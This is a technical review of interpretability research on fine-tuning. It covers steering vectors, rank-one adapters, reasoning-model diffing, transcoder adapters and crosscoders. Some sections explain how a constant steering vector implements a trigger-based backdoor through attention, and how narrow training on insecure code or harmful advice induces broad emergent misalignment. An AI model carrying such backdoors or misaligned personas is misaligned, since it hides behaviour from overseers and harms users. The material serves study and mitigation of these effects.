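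Wang and colleagues think the base model already represents concepts such as caution or London, and both kinds of training push its activations towards these representations. The best support comes from the vectors extracted from the safe-behaviour adapter. The words these vectors promote most include "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors extracted for the other tasks have no such readable meaning.

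For a codename, an obvious guess at the right vector is the activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". This vector works well in early layers. But the trained vectors have very low cosine similarity with it, and with each other when training starts from different random points.

### A constant vector that acts as a backdoor

In the backdoor task, the model has to choose the risky option only when the trigger is in the prompt. Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, even though the task seems to need an edit that depends on the input. On new prompts of the kind used in training, the model behaved correctly almost every time.

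A constant shift of the final hidden state couldn't achieve this, for the reason that the two questions about Paris illustrated. But the researchers added their vector earlier, where attention layers could still react to it. An attention head compares a query vector $q$ from the current token with a key vector $k_j$ from each earlier token, then copies more information from the tokens whose keys match best. If $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces the queries, and normalisation is left out, adding $s$ changes each comparison to

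$$(q + W_Q s)\cdot k_j = q\cdot k_j + (W_Q s)\cdot k_j.$$

Suppose only the trigger token's key points in the direction of $W_Q s$. In a prompt of ten tokens with equal scores, the trigger receives 10% of the head's attention. If adding the vector $s$ raises the trigger's score by 5, its share rises to 94%, and the head copies whatever that token carries, which may include a push towards risk. In a prompt without the trigger, no token has a matching key, so the attention pattern stays the same.

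To test this account, the researchers ran the steered model with the base model's queries for the last token. When they did this in all layers, the backdoor stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary, but it shows that the changed queries were necessary. The vector is constant, but its effect depends on information about the trigger that the base model had already computed. The model failed the out-of-context test. With either the adapter or the vector, it was worse at reporting its backdoor than the original model.

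### Rank one in 448 places

Jake Ward, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai applied a looser constraint to a harder task in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained only rank-one adapters and compared the result with a full fine-tune. The table shows the published accuracies converted into numbers of correct answers.

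| Benchmark | Questions | Base model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tune | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 7 | 15 | 18 | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 500 | 417 | 455 | 461 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 97 | 115 | 117 | 90% |

The adapters recovered most of the gain on all three benchmarks, but the differences between the recovery percentages mean little. On AIME, one more correct answer would have raised recovery by 9 percentage points.

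"Rank one" describes the change to each matrix rather than to the model as a whole. Ward and colleagues put an adapter on seven matrices in each of 64 layers, for a total of 448 adapters, each with its own read direction and write direction. Together the adapters have about 8.4 million trained numbers, which is less than 0.03% of the model but far more than the 5,120 in a steering vector at one layer. At each token the adapters produce 448 separate activations, and those in later layers depend on the changes made by adapters in earlier layers.

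Most of the adapters don't write directly to the residual stream either, because only two of the seven matrices in a layer do. The others change what an attention head attends to or copies, or how strongly the MLP's neurons respond. When the researchers removed adapters one at a time, removing those on the matrices that gate the neurons changed the output most on average. Describing this fine-tune as a set of directions added to the stream would therefore leave out the adapters with the largest effect.

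The small number of activations made the change easier to study. Some adapters respond to something recognisable, such as the word "Wait", single-letter variables in mathematics or the numbers in the names of molecules. An automatic classifier judged 22% of the adapters to have one clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary neurons. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The classifier judged 62% of those features to be clear.

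These labels describe when an adapter is active, not how it affects the model's reasoning. The researchers tried to show an effect by steering the model with the adapters' directions, but the results were inconclusive. They saw little change until they steered at more than 50 times the normal activation, and by then the model tended to keep interrupting itself with "Wait". The gain may depend on many adapters acting together, in which case no single direction would reproduce it at a normal strength.

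A match in benchmark scores also doesn't show that the full fine-tune had a similar structure. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tests this more directly with a copied edit. The researchers trained all the weights freely, then split the change to each matrix into rank-one pieces,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the size of each piece. Keeping only the largest piece, with its strength adjusted, reproduced nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. Free training had therefore put enough for the improvement into one direction per matrix, without anyone requiring it to. Some of the other large pieces also gave substantial gains, so the largest wasn't the only one that mattered.

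Constrained training may still exaggerate this pattern. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the largest piece accounts for more of the change in models trained with LoRA than in models trained in full. Both studies used reinforcement learning, so they don't show that a full fine-tune on DeepSeek R1's solutions would have the same structure.

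### Different mechanisms at different layers

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, asked how a fitted vector improves reasoning. They added vectors to the residual stream of two models and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They tried a vector at every layer and a single vector at one layer. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks and, in brackets, the recovery.

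| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base, sampled | 14.3 (0%) | 11.7 (0%) |
| Base, always choosing the likeliest token | 24.8 (36%) | 21.5 (67%) |
| One vector, at layer 14 (Qwen) or 9 (Llama) | 40.0 (87%) | 24.7 (88%) |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 (97%) | 25.8 (96%) |
| Full fine-tune | 43.8 (100%) | 26.4 (100%) |

The second row is the unedited base model, choosing the most likely token at each step. This change alone closes two thirds of Llama's gap. The other models sampled each token according to its probability, which leads a base model to make many mistakes. Much of the recovery may therefore come from making the model less random rather than from better reasoning. When all the models chose the most likely token, some of the single vectors did as well as a vector at every layer.

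A vector added after Qwen's last layer can't influence any further computation for the current token, but it still recovered 51% of the gain from the training run. It mostly made the word "To" more likely at the start of the answer. Sinii and colleagues checked this by adding "To" to the end of every prompt, which raised the unedited base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the equivalent word was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

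The vector one layer earlier worked differently. The researchers passed it into only selected parts of Qwen's final layer. Most of its gain remained when it skipped attention, so it worked mainly through the MLP and directly on the output. It favoured "To", and it also favoured words that continue a calculation over words that end one.

The remainder came through a single attention head, but not through a change in what the head attended to. Because a head's attention weights $a_j$ sum to 1, adding the same vector to every token changes the head's weighted average by a constant:

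$$\sum_j a_j\,(V_j + W_V s) = \sum_j a_j V_j + W_V s.$$

Here $V_j$ is the information that the head can copy from token $j$, and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces it. The last term is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. The vector here passed through an attention head without changing the attention pattern, whereas in the backdoor model the vector acted by redirecting attention. In Llama, no single head accounted for the remainder.

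As the effects of vectors from earlier layers moved through the network, they became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. By the end of Qwen, the average effects of vectors from all layers except the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the last-layer vector. The direction at a given layer also mattered. At layers 14 and 15, the researchers trained new vectors that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither matched the original's score.

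If training can find a useful vector at almost any layer, and these vectors work in different ways, then a vector's success at one layer is poor evidence that the full fine-tune acted there. Sinii and colleagues studied the mechanisms of the steered models but not of the fully trained ones. To connect the two, a researcher would have to check whether the full fine-tune shows the same signs, such as a preference for "To" or dependence on the final MLP.

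### When the constraint changes what the model learns

A tight constraint can also produce a behaviour that full fine-tuning would not. The clearest examples come from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 by training models to write code with security flaws.

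Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The rank-1 model, the most constrained, wrote the least insecure code and gave the most misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Its misalignment rate on those questions was 10.4%, compared with 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Over the same range of ranks, the share of the model's code that was insecure rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%.

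Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code, so it instead activates a misaligned character that the base model can already produce, because such a character is somewhat more likely to write such code. A larger change to the model can add the skill without activating the character.

The pattern comes from one training run per rank, and it didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model. The higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, so the researchers attribute the decline to how far training went, not to rank alone. The type of data also matters, since full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice made about 22% of the answers misaligned. In an earlier, noisier experiment, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* found that some misalignment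 remained at high ranks, which also suggests that the constraint isn't the only cause.

Steering vectors can generalise in the same way. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, a vector trained on a single example of harmful code led a model to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. The post's author thinks that a single vector has so few degrees of freedom that training can hardly find a solution specific to the example. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues got better out-of-context reasoning from one adapter than from adapters in every layer.

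Full fine-tuning on insecure code causes little broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B, but anyone who studied only the rank-one model could conclude that training on this data makes the model broadly misaligned. Researchers therefore need to measure the behaviour in the full fine-tune before using a small edit to explain it.

### Using a direction from one fine-tune on another

Turner, Soligo and colleagues used rank-one adapters in 2025 to make Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned, then tested whether a direction from one fine-tune could remove the behaviour from another. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, summarises the results. They computed a unit vector $\hat{d}$ from average differences in activations at layer 24, and removed the part of the residual stream that pointed along it:

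$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d}.$$

Removing the direction at every layer cut the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone cut the share to 4%. Removing the same direction from two other models, trained on different harmful data with different adapters, eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

Removing misalignment from the other two fine-tunes is stronger evidence than removing it from the original model. A direction computed from one fine-tune may reflect something peculiar to it, such as the topic of its training data or its random initialization. The other two fine-tunes weren't used to compute the direction, so it is unlikely to have removed their misalignment unless the models had something in common. A vector trained to match a target and tested on the same target could succeed even if it captured only that target's peculiarities.

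But what the three fine-tunes had in common need not be what fine-tuning changed. The base model may have a general direction for harmful answers, and removing it could suppress such answers whatever caused them, much as subtracting a toxicity probe reduces toxic text. All three fine-tunes also started from the same model, as Drake and Eberstadt point out. They also tried a harder transfer, between two models that shared only their pretraining. Adding the direction had a real but small effect, making 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

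In the rank-one models, Nadaf reports a cosine similarity of only 0.04 between the direction that removes the behaviour and the direction that the adapter writes. Later layers turn the adapter's effect into a different direction, which carries the misalignment. So even when a fine-tune is a single rank-one update, the vector that best controls the behaviour isn't necessarily the one that training added.

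Nadaf's own experiments show that a subspace can produce a behaviour without fully explaining it in a fine-tuned model. He had the original Qwen model read the same text after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and extracted a four-dimensional subspace from the differences in its activations. Adding activation within this subspace made up to 45.4% of the original model's answers misaligned, compared with 27.7% for a model fine-tuned on harmful advice. Yet removing the subspace from the fine-tuned model eliminated only 36% of its misalignment.

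Transfer can also fail badly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and on insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%.

The format of the training data seems to matter a great deal. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as code, the direction it produced in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original direction. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had used medical, financial and sports advice, all written as answers to people asking for help. Their successful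 transfers may therefore reflect what those datasets share rather than what all emergent misalignment has in common.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the same three kinds of advice and ranked attention heads by how far each one moved the base model towards misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every model. Returning the five heads' outputs to their base values reduced the share of misaligned answers in every model.

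| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads returned to base | Random heads returned to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The researchers then transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. The transferred outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. Heads trained on different data could therefore partly replace one another, which comes closer to showing a shared mechanism than finding similar directions does. The test used only nine prompts, and the answers compared all came from the medical model, which may have made the three models look more alike.

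The comparison with random heads shows that the choice of heads mattered, and a transferred direction needs the same kind of control. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) transferred directions between four model families, using a learned mapping between models' activations. The transferred directions reduced one unwanted behaviour, writing code where it didn't belong, by 13 to 46 percentage points, but random and perpendicular directions of the same strength worked about as well.

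## Rebuilding a fine-tune from interpretable parts

Ward, Riechers and Shai trained hundreds of rank-one adapters to reproduce a reasoning fine-tune, then had trouble finding out what the adapters did. Other researchers try from the start to break a fine-tune's effect into parts that a person can describe, such as splitting a problem into steps or recognising a false claim by the user. They judge the list of parts by how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour it reproduces. This work is a version of model diffing, the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's internals.

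So far these methods rebuild only part of the fine-tuned model and reuse the rest. One runs the fine-tuned model alongside the base model to direct the edits. Another keeps the fine-tuned model's attention layers, and a third keeps the second half of its layers. The reused part can produce some of the recovered effect, so a recovery score means little without a description of what was reused.

### One vector for each kind of reasoning step

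Venhoff and colleagues call their method constructive model diffing. They use it on reasoning models, and their hypothesis is that a base model can already carry out the individual steps of good reasoning, and that training mainly teaches when to use each one. If so, a base model that gets the right push at the right moment should solve problems about as well as the reasoning model. The method has five stages:

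1. The researchers have the reasoning model answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark that covers many subjects. They split the answers into about 430,000 sentences and average the model's activations over each one.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these averages. It has only 5 to 50 features and can use at most three of them for a sentence, which makes it a way of sorting sentences into categories. A language model then reads examples from each category and gives it a title, such as "Problem Decomposition".
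3. The reasoning model answers about 9,800 further questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The base model reads these answers and predicts every next token. Where its prediction differs from the token that the reasoning model wrote, the researchers record a disagreement, along with the category most active in the reasoning model.
4. They train one vector per category, and a small network that sets the vector's strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token at these disagreements.
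5. In the test, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. Whenever the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the matching vector goes into the base model's residual stream.

With $c$ for the category and $v_c$ for its vector, the edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha_c(h)\,v_c.$$

The small network computes a nonnegative strength $\alpha_c(h)$ for each category from the base model's activation $h$. Each category has a fixed direction, as a steering vector does, but its strength varies with the input, as in a rank-one update. With 15 categories and a 7-billion-parameter base model, the network has about 1.8 million trained parameters and the vectors have about 54,000 in total.

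The categories seem reasonably meaningful. A person who labelled 15 of them without seeing the language model's titles gave the same label for eight and a partly matching one for six. Where the labels differed, the person tended to name the topic, such as calculating physical properties, while the language model named the kind of step, such as applying known formulas. The researchers also retrained the autoencoder from five random starting points and found that 93% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with a feature in another run. That is weaker evidence than it looks if the directions within a single run also resemble each other, and the researchers report similarities near 1 between categories across their configurations.

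The experiments covered nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a reasoning model. Four of the reasoning models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, were trained only with reinforcement learning. Four others were distilled from DeepSeek R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its answers. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The last column gives the share of tokens at which the method steered the base model on the mathematics benchmark MATH500.

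| Training of the reasoning model | Pairs | Average recovery | Steered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 76% | 5–12% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 8.5% | 12–23% |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | 1 | about 20% | 23% |

The usual summary of these results is 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for models trained on a teacher's answers. The second figure includes QwQ-32B, so the method did worse on the purely distilled models than 11% suggests.

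The contrast fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses skills it already has, while imitation can add new ones. However, the method may also suit one group better, because its vectors were trained on reasoning that stopped at 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write much more than that. The categories also worked less well for some distilled models. Two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for 99% of the steering on MATH500 with the 14-billion-parameter distilled model. The three most common categories accounted for only 58% with the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model.

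The high scores are also harder to interpret because the models received different prompts. The base and steered models received a short request to answer the question, followed by the question itself, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. That instruction may explain some of the gap between the base and reasoning models. Sinii and colleagues raised a base model's accuracy by about 10 points by adding only "To" to the end of each prompt, so a base model with the full instruction would be a useful extra baseline.

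### How much the reasoning model contributes

Besides the control with random vectors, which pushed recovery below zero, the study has three more negative controls, all from its first version (October 2025) and all for QwQ-32B on MATH500. That version added a general vector as well as the category vectors. The researchers trained the general vector on a random sample of the reasoning model's answers to capture features common to those answers, such as writing in the first person.

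| Edit to the base model | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector, random vectors in place of the category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector, trained category vectors in random order | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full method | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that both the directions and the timing matter, and the drop of about 7 points in each control supports this. But the general vector alone produced 13 of the 21 points that the full method gained over the base model, so most of the recovery in this experiment didn't depend on the categories.

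The reasoning model also had more control in that version. At each steered position, the researchers tried several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. Average recovery for the four distilled pairs was 42% across two benchmarks, compared with 8.5% in the later version, where the small network sets the strength. The drop is consistent with some of the earlier recovery having come from the reasoning model's choice of tokens, but the researchers also changed the prompts and the training, which may also have contributed.

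In both versions, the reasoning model still decides where to steer and which category to use. The low share of steered tokens mainly reflects how rarely the two models disagree, so it doesn't show that this help is minor. If the researchers had instead inserted the reasoning model's preferred token at every disagreement, the base model would have written exactly what the reasoning model writes when it always takes its most likely token. That intervention would also have changed only a small share of the tokens, but the result would show nothing about what the base model can do.

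The category vectors are meant to prevent this kind of copying, since the reasoning model can only pick from a short list. In the first version of the paper, the researchers argue that 15 vectors carry too little information to dictate the right tokens on hundreds of different problems. A single choice does carry little information, but a long answer involves many choices. In a 1,000-token answer with steering at 12% of the tokens, the pattern of where to steer can carry up to about 530 bits, and the 120 choices among 15 categories can carry up to about 470 more. A whole number below 1,000, a typical answer to a competition problem, takes only ten bits. These are upper limits, and nothing suggests that the models use the signal as a code. But the limit on information is too loose to rule out that some of the answer's content comes from the reasoning model.

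A simpler mechanism is more plausible. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54 and the reasoning model would write 56. The disagreement alone shows that the base model's first choice is doubtful. A vector that made the base model switch to its second choice would correct many such errors, whatever the vector's category was called. The control shows that random vectors don't do this, but training could have found one that does.

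The paper's worked example shows how hard it is to separate the two contributions. The problem asks for the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$ when $ax^2 + bx + c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The base model alone got it wrong. With steering at about 12% of its tokens, it first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried $a = 8$, $b = -8$ and $c = 1$, and gave the correct answer, 17. The researchers present the remark that 1 seemed too low as self-checking caused by steering. But the reasoning model was reading the same text, and its disagreements may have signalled that 1 was wrong.

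If the vectors work as intended, the experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out reasoning steps when something else triggers them. It supports only by elimination the claim that training teaches when to take each step, because the method takes the timing from the reasoning model without explaining it. A stronger test of that claim would replace the reasoning model with a small gate that reads only the base model's activations, like the gate rank-one adapters already have.

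### Adapters for the change in each MLP

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, built an edited model that runs without a second one beside it. Their starting point is the transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP layer using many features, of which only a few are active at once. A normal transcoder has to reproduce everything the MLP does. Hu and colleagues instead trained one for each layer to reproduce only the difference between the fine-tuned MLP and the base MLP:

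$$T(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot x + c_i)\, b_i.$$

Each term is a feature that takes the input's dot product with $a_i$, adds a constant $c_i$, applies ReLU, and multiplies the direction $b_i$ by the result. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which a rank-one update does not do. With $c_i = -1$, the feature outputs zero when the dot product is 0.3 and half of $b_i$ when it is 1.5. A feature can therefore have no effect on most text and a clear effect on some.

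One layer of the edited model then computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h') + T(h').$$

The attention comes from the fine-tuned model, as do the embeddings. The adapters account only for changes in the MLPs.

The researchers applied the method to two pairs: Qwen2.5-Math-7B with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek R1's answers, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. For the smaller pair, they used 8,192 features in each of 28 layers. This required about 1.6 billion trained parameters, roughly a fifth as many as the model has. The edit is therefore much larger than a steering vector, but it is small in the sense that few of its features are active at once. The adapters for this pair averaged between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for transcoders that imitate a whole MLP.

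Training balances several losses:

- The output loss is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities and the edited model's.
- The hidden-state loss is the squared distance between the two models' residual streams after each layer, relative to the squared length of the fine-tuned model's.
- The bridging loss is the output loss for models made by joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other.
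- The sparsity loss penalises active features, with a larger penalty for those that write more to the stream.

The bridging loss addresses a problem with any edit that spans many layers. If training rewarded only the final output, an adapter in layer 20 could learn to repair mistakes made in layer 5. The whole model would behave correctly even though no single adapter did the same job as the change it replaced. To discourage this, the researchers pick a random layer at each training step and join the edited model to the real fine-tuned model there, in both directions. The edited layers on each side of the join then have to work with the fine-tuned model's layers on the other side.

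They also trained an adapter without the bridging loss. Its hidden states stayed very close to the fine-tuned model's, but predictions got worse when they put its layers into the real model, especially at the end of the network. A small average error in the activations can fall in directions that matter to later layers. Adapters trained with the bridging loss did better on this test. Replacing only some layers of the fine-tuned model always changed its predictions less than replacing all of them, so the adapters don't seem to rely heavily on later adapters to cancel their errors.

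To test the smaller model's predictions, the researchers ran each version on 5 million tokens written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and counted how often its most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's. The skyline model has the fine-tuned attention, no adapters, and MLPs retrained in full on the same data.

| Model | Next-token error | Share of the base model's error removed |
|---|---|---|
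| Base model | 39.2% | 0% |
| Hybrid: fine-tuned attention, base MLPs | 28.5% | 27% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% | 65% |
| Adapters, 10 active features per token | 9.2% | 77% |
| Skyline | 8.5% | 78% |

The hybrid is the baseline for the adapters. It has none itself, but its borrowed attention and embeddings already remove 27% of the base model's error. From there, the densest set of adapters lowers the error by another 19.3 points and the skyline lowers it by 20.0, so features that are mostly inactive do nearly as well as unrestricted training of the MLPs. Even the sparsest set achieves three quarters of the skyline's reduction.

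Most of the remaining 9.2% error must come from something other than a limit of sparse features, because full retraining leaves almost as much. Hu and colleagues point to the training data. They trained the adapters on about 50,000 answers by QwQ-32B, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had learned from 800,000 examples by DeepSeek R1.

The benchmark results support this. For the larger pair, where the data came from the right model, the adapters nearly matched QwQ-32B's accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions. For the smaller pair, they reproduced the long answers but fell short in accuracy by about as much as the skyline did. In a February 2026 version of the paper, which covered only the smaller pair, Hu and colleagues put the usual recovery in accuracy at 50% to 90%.

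Writing whole answers is a harder test than predicting the next token of someone else's text, because a model's early mistakes affect what it writes later. The edited models could write answers thousands of tokens long, though less reliably than the fine-tuned model. When an average of 1.4 features were active, 8.3% of answers ended in repetitive text, compared with 0.2% for the fine-tuned model and 31.6% for the hybrid.

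The fine-tuned attention isn't enough to produce reasoning by itself. Across the four benchmarks, the hybrid averaged 29.4% accuracy with answers of about 1,240 tokens. Giving it worked examples made it worse, and retraining its normalisation steps changed almost nothing. But the adapters might fail without the fine-tuned attention, and testing them with the base model's attention would show how much they depend on it. The results so far show that sparse changes to the MLPs are enough when the attention has already changed, but they don't explain the attention changes.

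### What the adapter features do

Since the adapters model only the difference between two sets of MLPs, every feature represents part of what fine-tuning changed. To test how interpretable these features are to people, the researchers had a language model describe each one from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 82% to 84% of the time for text that activated the feature most strongly, compared with 80% for ordinary neurons. The descriptions fit a feature's typical responses less well, with accuracy of only 69% to 73% on randomly chosen text that activated it, where guessing would give 50%.

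For the smaller model pair, another language model sorted the features by topic. About 48% looked like features any language model would have, such as ones that respond to punctuation or common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 9% responded to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or rechecking an assumption. Training the model to reason therefore also changed much that has no obvious connection with reasoning.

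To see what each class contributes, the researchers added each class to the hybrid separately. They always included 811 *template features*, which respond only to formatting tokens, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Without these features, the model's output was often incoherent.

| Features added to the hybrid | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
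|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 1,237 |
| Template | 46.5% | 1,504 |
| Template and technical | 47.8% | 1,787 |
| Template and general language | 48.5% | 2,402 |
| Template and reasoning | 49.6% | 4,233 |
| Whole adapter | 55.2% | 7,216 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that reasoning features add many more tokens per point of accuracy than the other two classes of features do. But reasoning features, by far the smallest class, also raised accuracy the most in absolute terms, although the gains differed by only one or two points between classes.

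The template features have a much larger effect. They produced two thirds of the whole adapter's gain in accuracy while making answers only slightly longer. One likely reason is that they keep the hybrid from repeating itself, which spoiled nearly a third of its answers. The gain from 29.4% to 46.5% may therefore come more from getting the borrowed parts to work together than from better reasoning.

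The researchers then studied in detail why reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait", even after a correct result. On a competition problem about number bases, the model correctly found that the answer was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". The researchers traced which features contributed to this prediction and which earlier features those depended on. The largest contributions came from features that directly promote words of hesitation, which depended on template features and on what the base model's layers had computed. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no adapter feature that checked the result.

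Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the MLPs to produce "Wait" almost automatically. The model may still check its work elsewhere, perhaps in the base model's MLPs or in the fine-tuned attention, which the adapters don't break into features.

To test this account, the researchers collected all 4,812 features that had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most. These hesitation features and the template features together numbered 5,623, or about 2.5% of the adapter. Removing all 5,623 cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Adding both groups to the hybrid brought the frequency back to 5.5 and restored about three quarters of the length. Both groups were needed, since the frequency was only 0.2 with the template features alone and 1.5 with the hesitation features alone.

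Removing features that promote "wait" is bound to make the word rarer, so the effects on length and accuracy are more informative. Without the 5,623 features, accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four. Changing 50,000 random features affected hesitation and length less than changing these 5,623.

The researchers also tested the features in the fine-tuned model itself, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When they subtracted half of what the 5,623 features write, the model's answers became shorter here too, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. Subtracting the full amount made its text incoherent. This is a stronger test than most because an edit that only imitated the fine-tune's behaviour would not be expected to work in the fine-tuned model, so the features must correspond at least roughly to something that model uses.

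### Crosscoders and chat tuning

The nearest equivalent for preference training is *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The comparison covers all the training that turned the base version into the chat version, so it can't isolate the effect of preference pairs.

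Their tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that represents two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder describes their activations at layer 13, in the middle of the network, using a shared set of features:

$$h_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h_{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

This description omits a constant term for each model. A feature has the same activation $f_j$ in both models, but its direction can differ. If the base direction $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a length near zero, the feature contributes only to the chat model. Earlier researchers interpreted such features as concepts that chat training had introduced.

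Minder and colleagues found that many of the features that seemed new in the chat model were artefacts of the training loss. For each feature, the usual loss adds a penalty equal to its activation times the summed lengths of its two directions, one for each model. Suppose a concept has an activation of 5 in both models, with directions of length 1. A single shared feature adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the loss, and two separate features, one for each model, add 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, and if the crosscoder learns two separate features, one of them will seem new in the chat model. The penalty can also shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero when the concept is merely weaker in the base model. The researchers avoided both problems by limiting the number of active features instead, since one shared feature uses up less of the limit than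 two separate ones.

They used a reproduction test to check whether this helped. For a set of features $S$, they took the base model's activation at layer 13, added what those features contribute to the chat model,

$$h_S = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence from the real chat model's next-token probabilities, using 512 conversations. The baseline, with no features added, is the base model's first half joined to the chat model's second half.

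With the new crosscoder, the features ranked as more specific to the chat model also did more to reproduce its behavior. The researchers split the 3,176 highest-ranked features into an upper and a lower half. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, the upper half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. With the old crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half. Without the attempt to rebuild the chat model from them, the old features could have been mistaken for a list of what chat training adds.

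Replacing the crosscoder's whole description of the base activation with its description of the chat activation reduced the divergence by 78% over those nine tokens, but by only 59% over full answers. The researchers also tried transferring only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder's description leaves out. This reduced the divergence slightly more than the features did over full answers, but less than half as much early in the answer. The features therefore capture much of how a chat model begins a reply, but miss a good deal of what distinguishes the rest of it.

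All changes to the later layers stay in place throughout, so these percentages, including the 59%, are shares of only the difference made by the first half of the network. The crosscoder also computes each $f_j$ from both models' activations, so the chat model has to run alongside the base model at every token. The test shows that the features carry the information, but not how a base model could compute their activations without the chat model.

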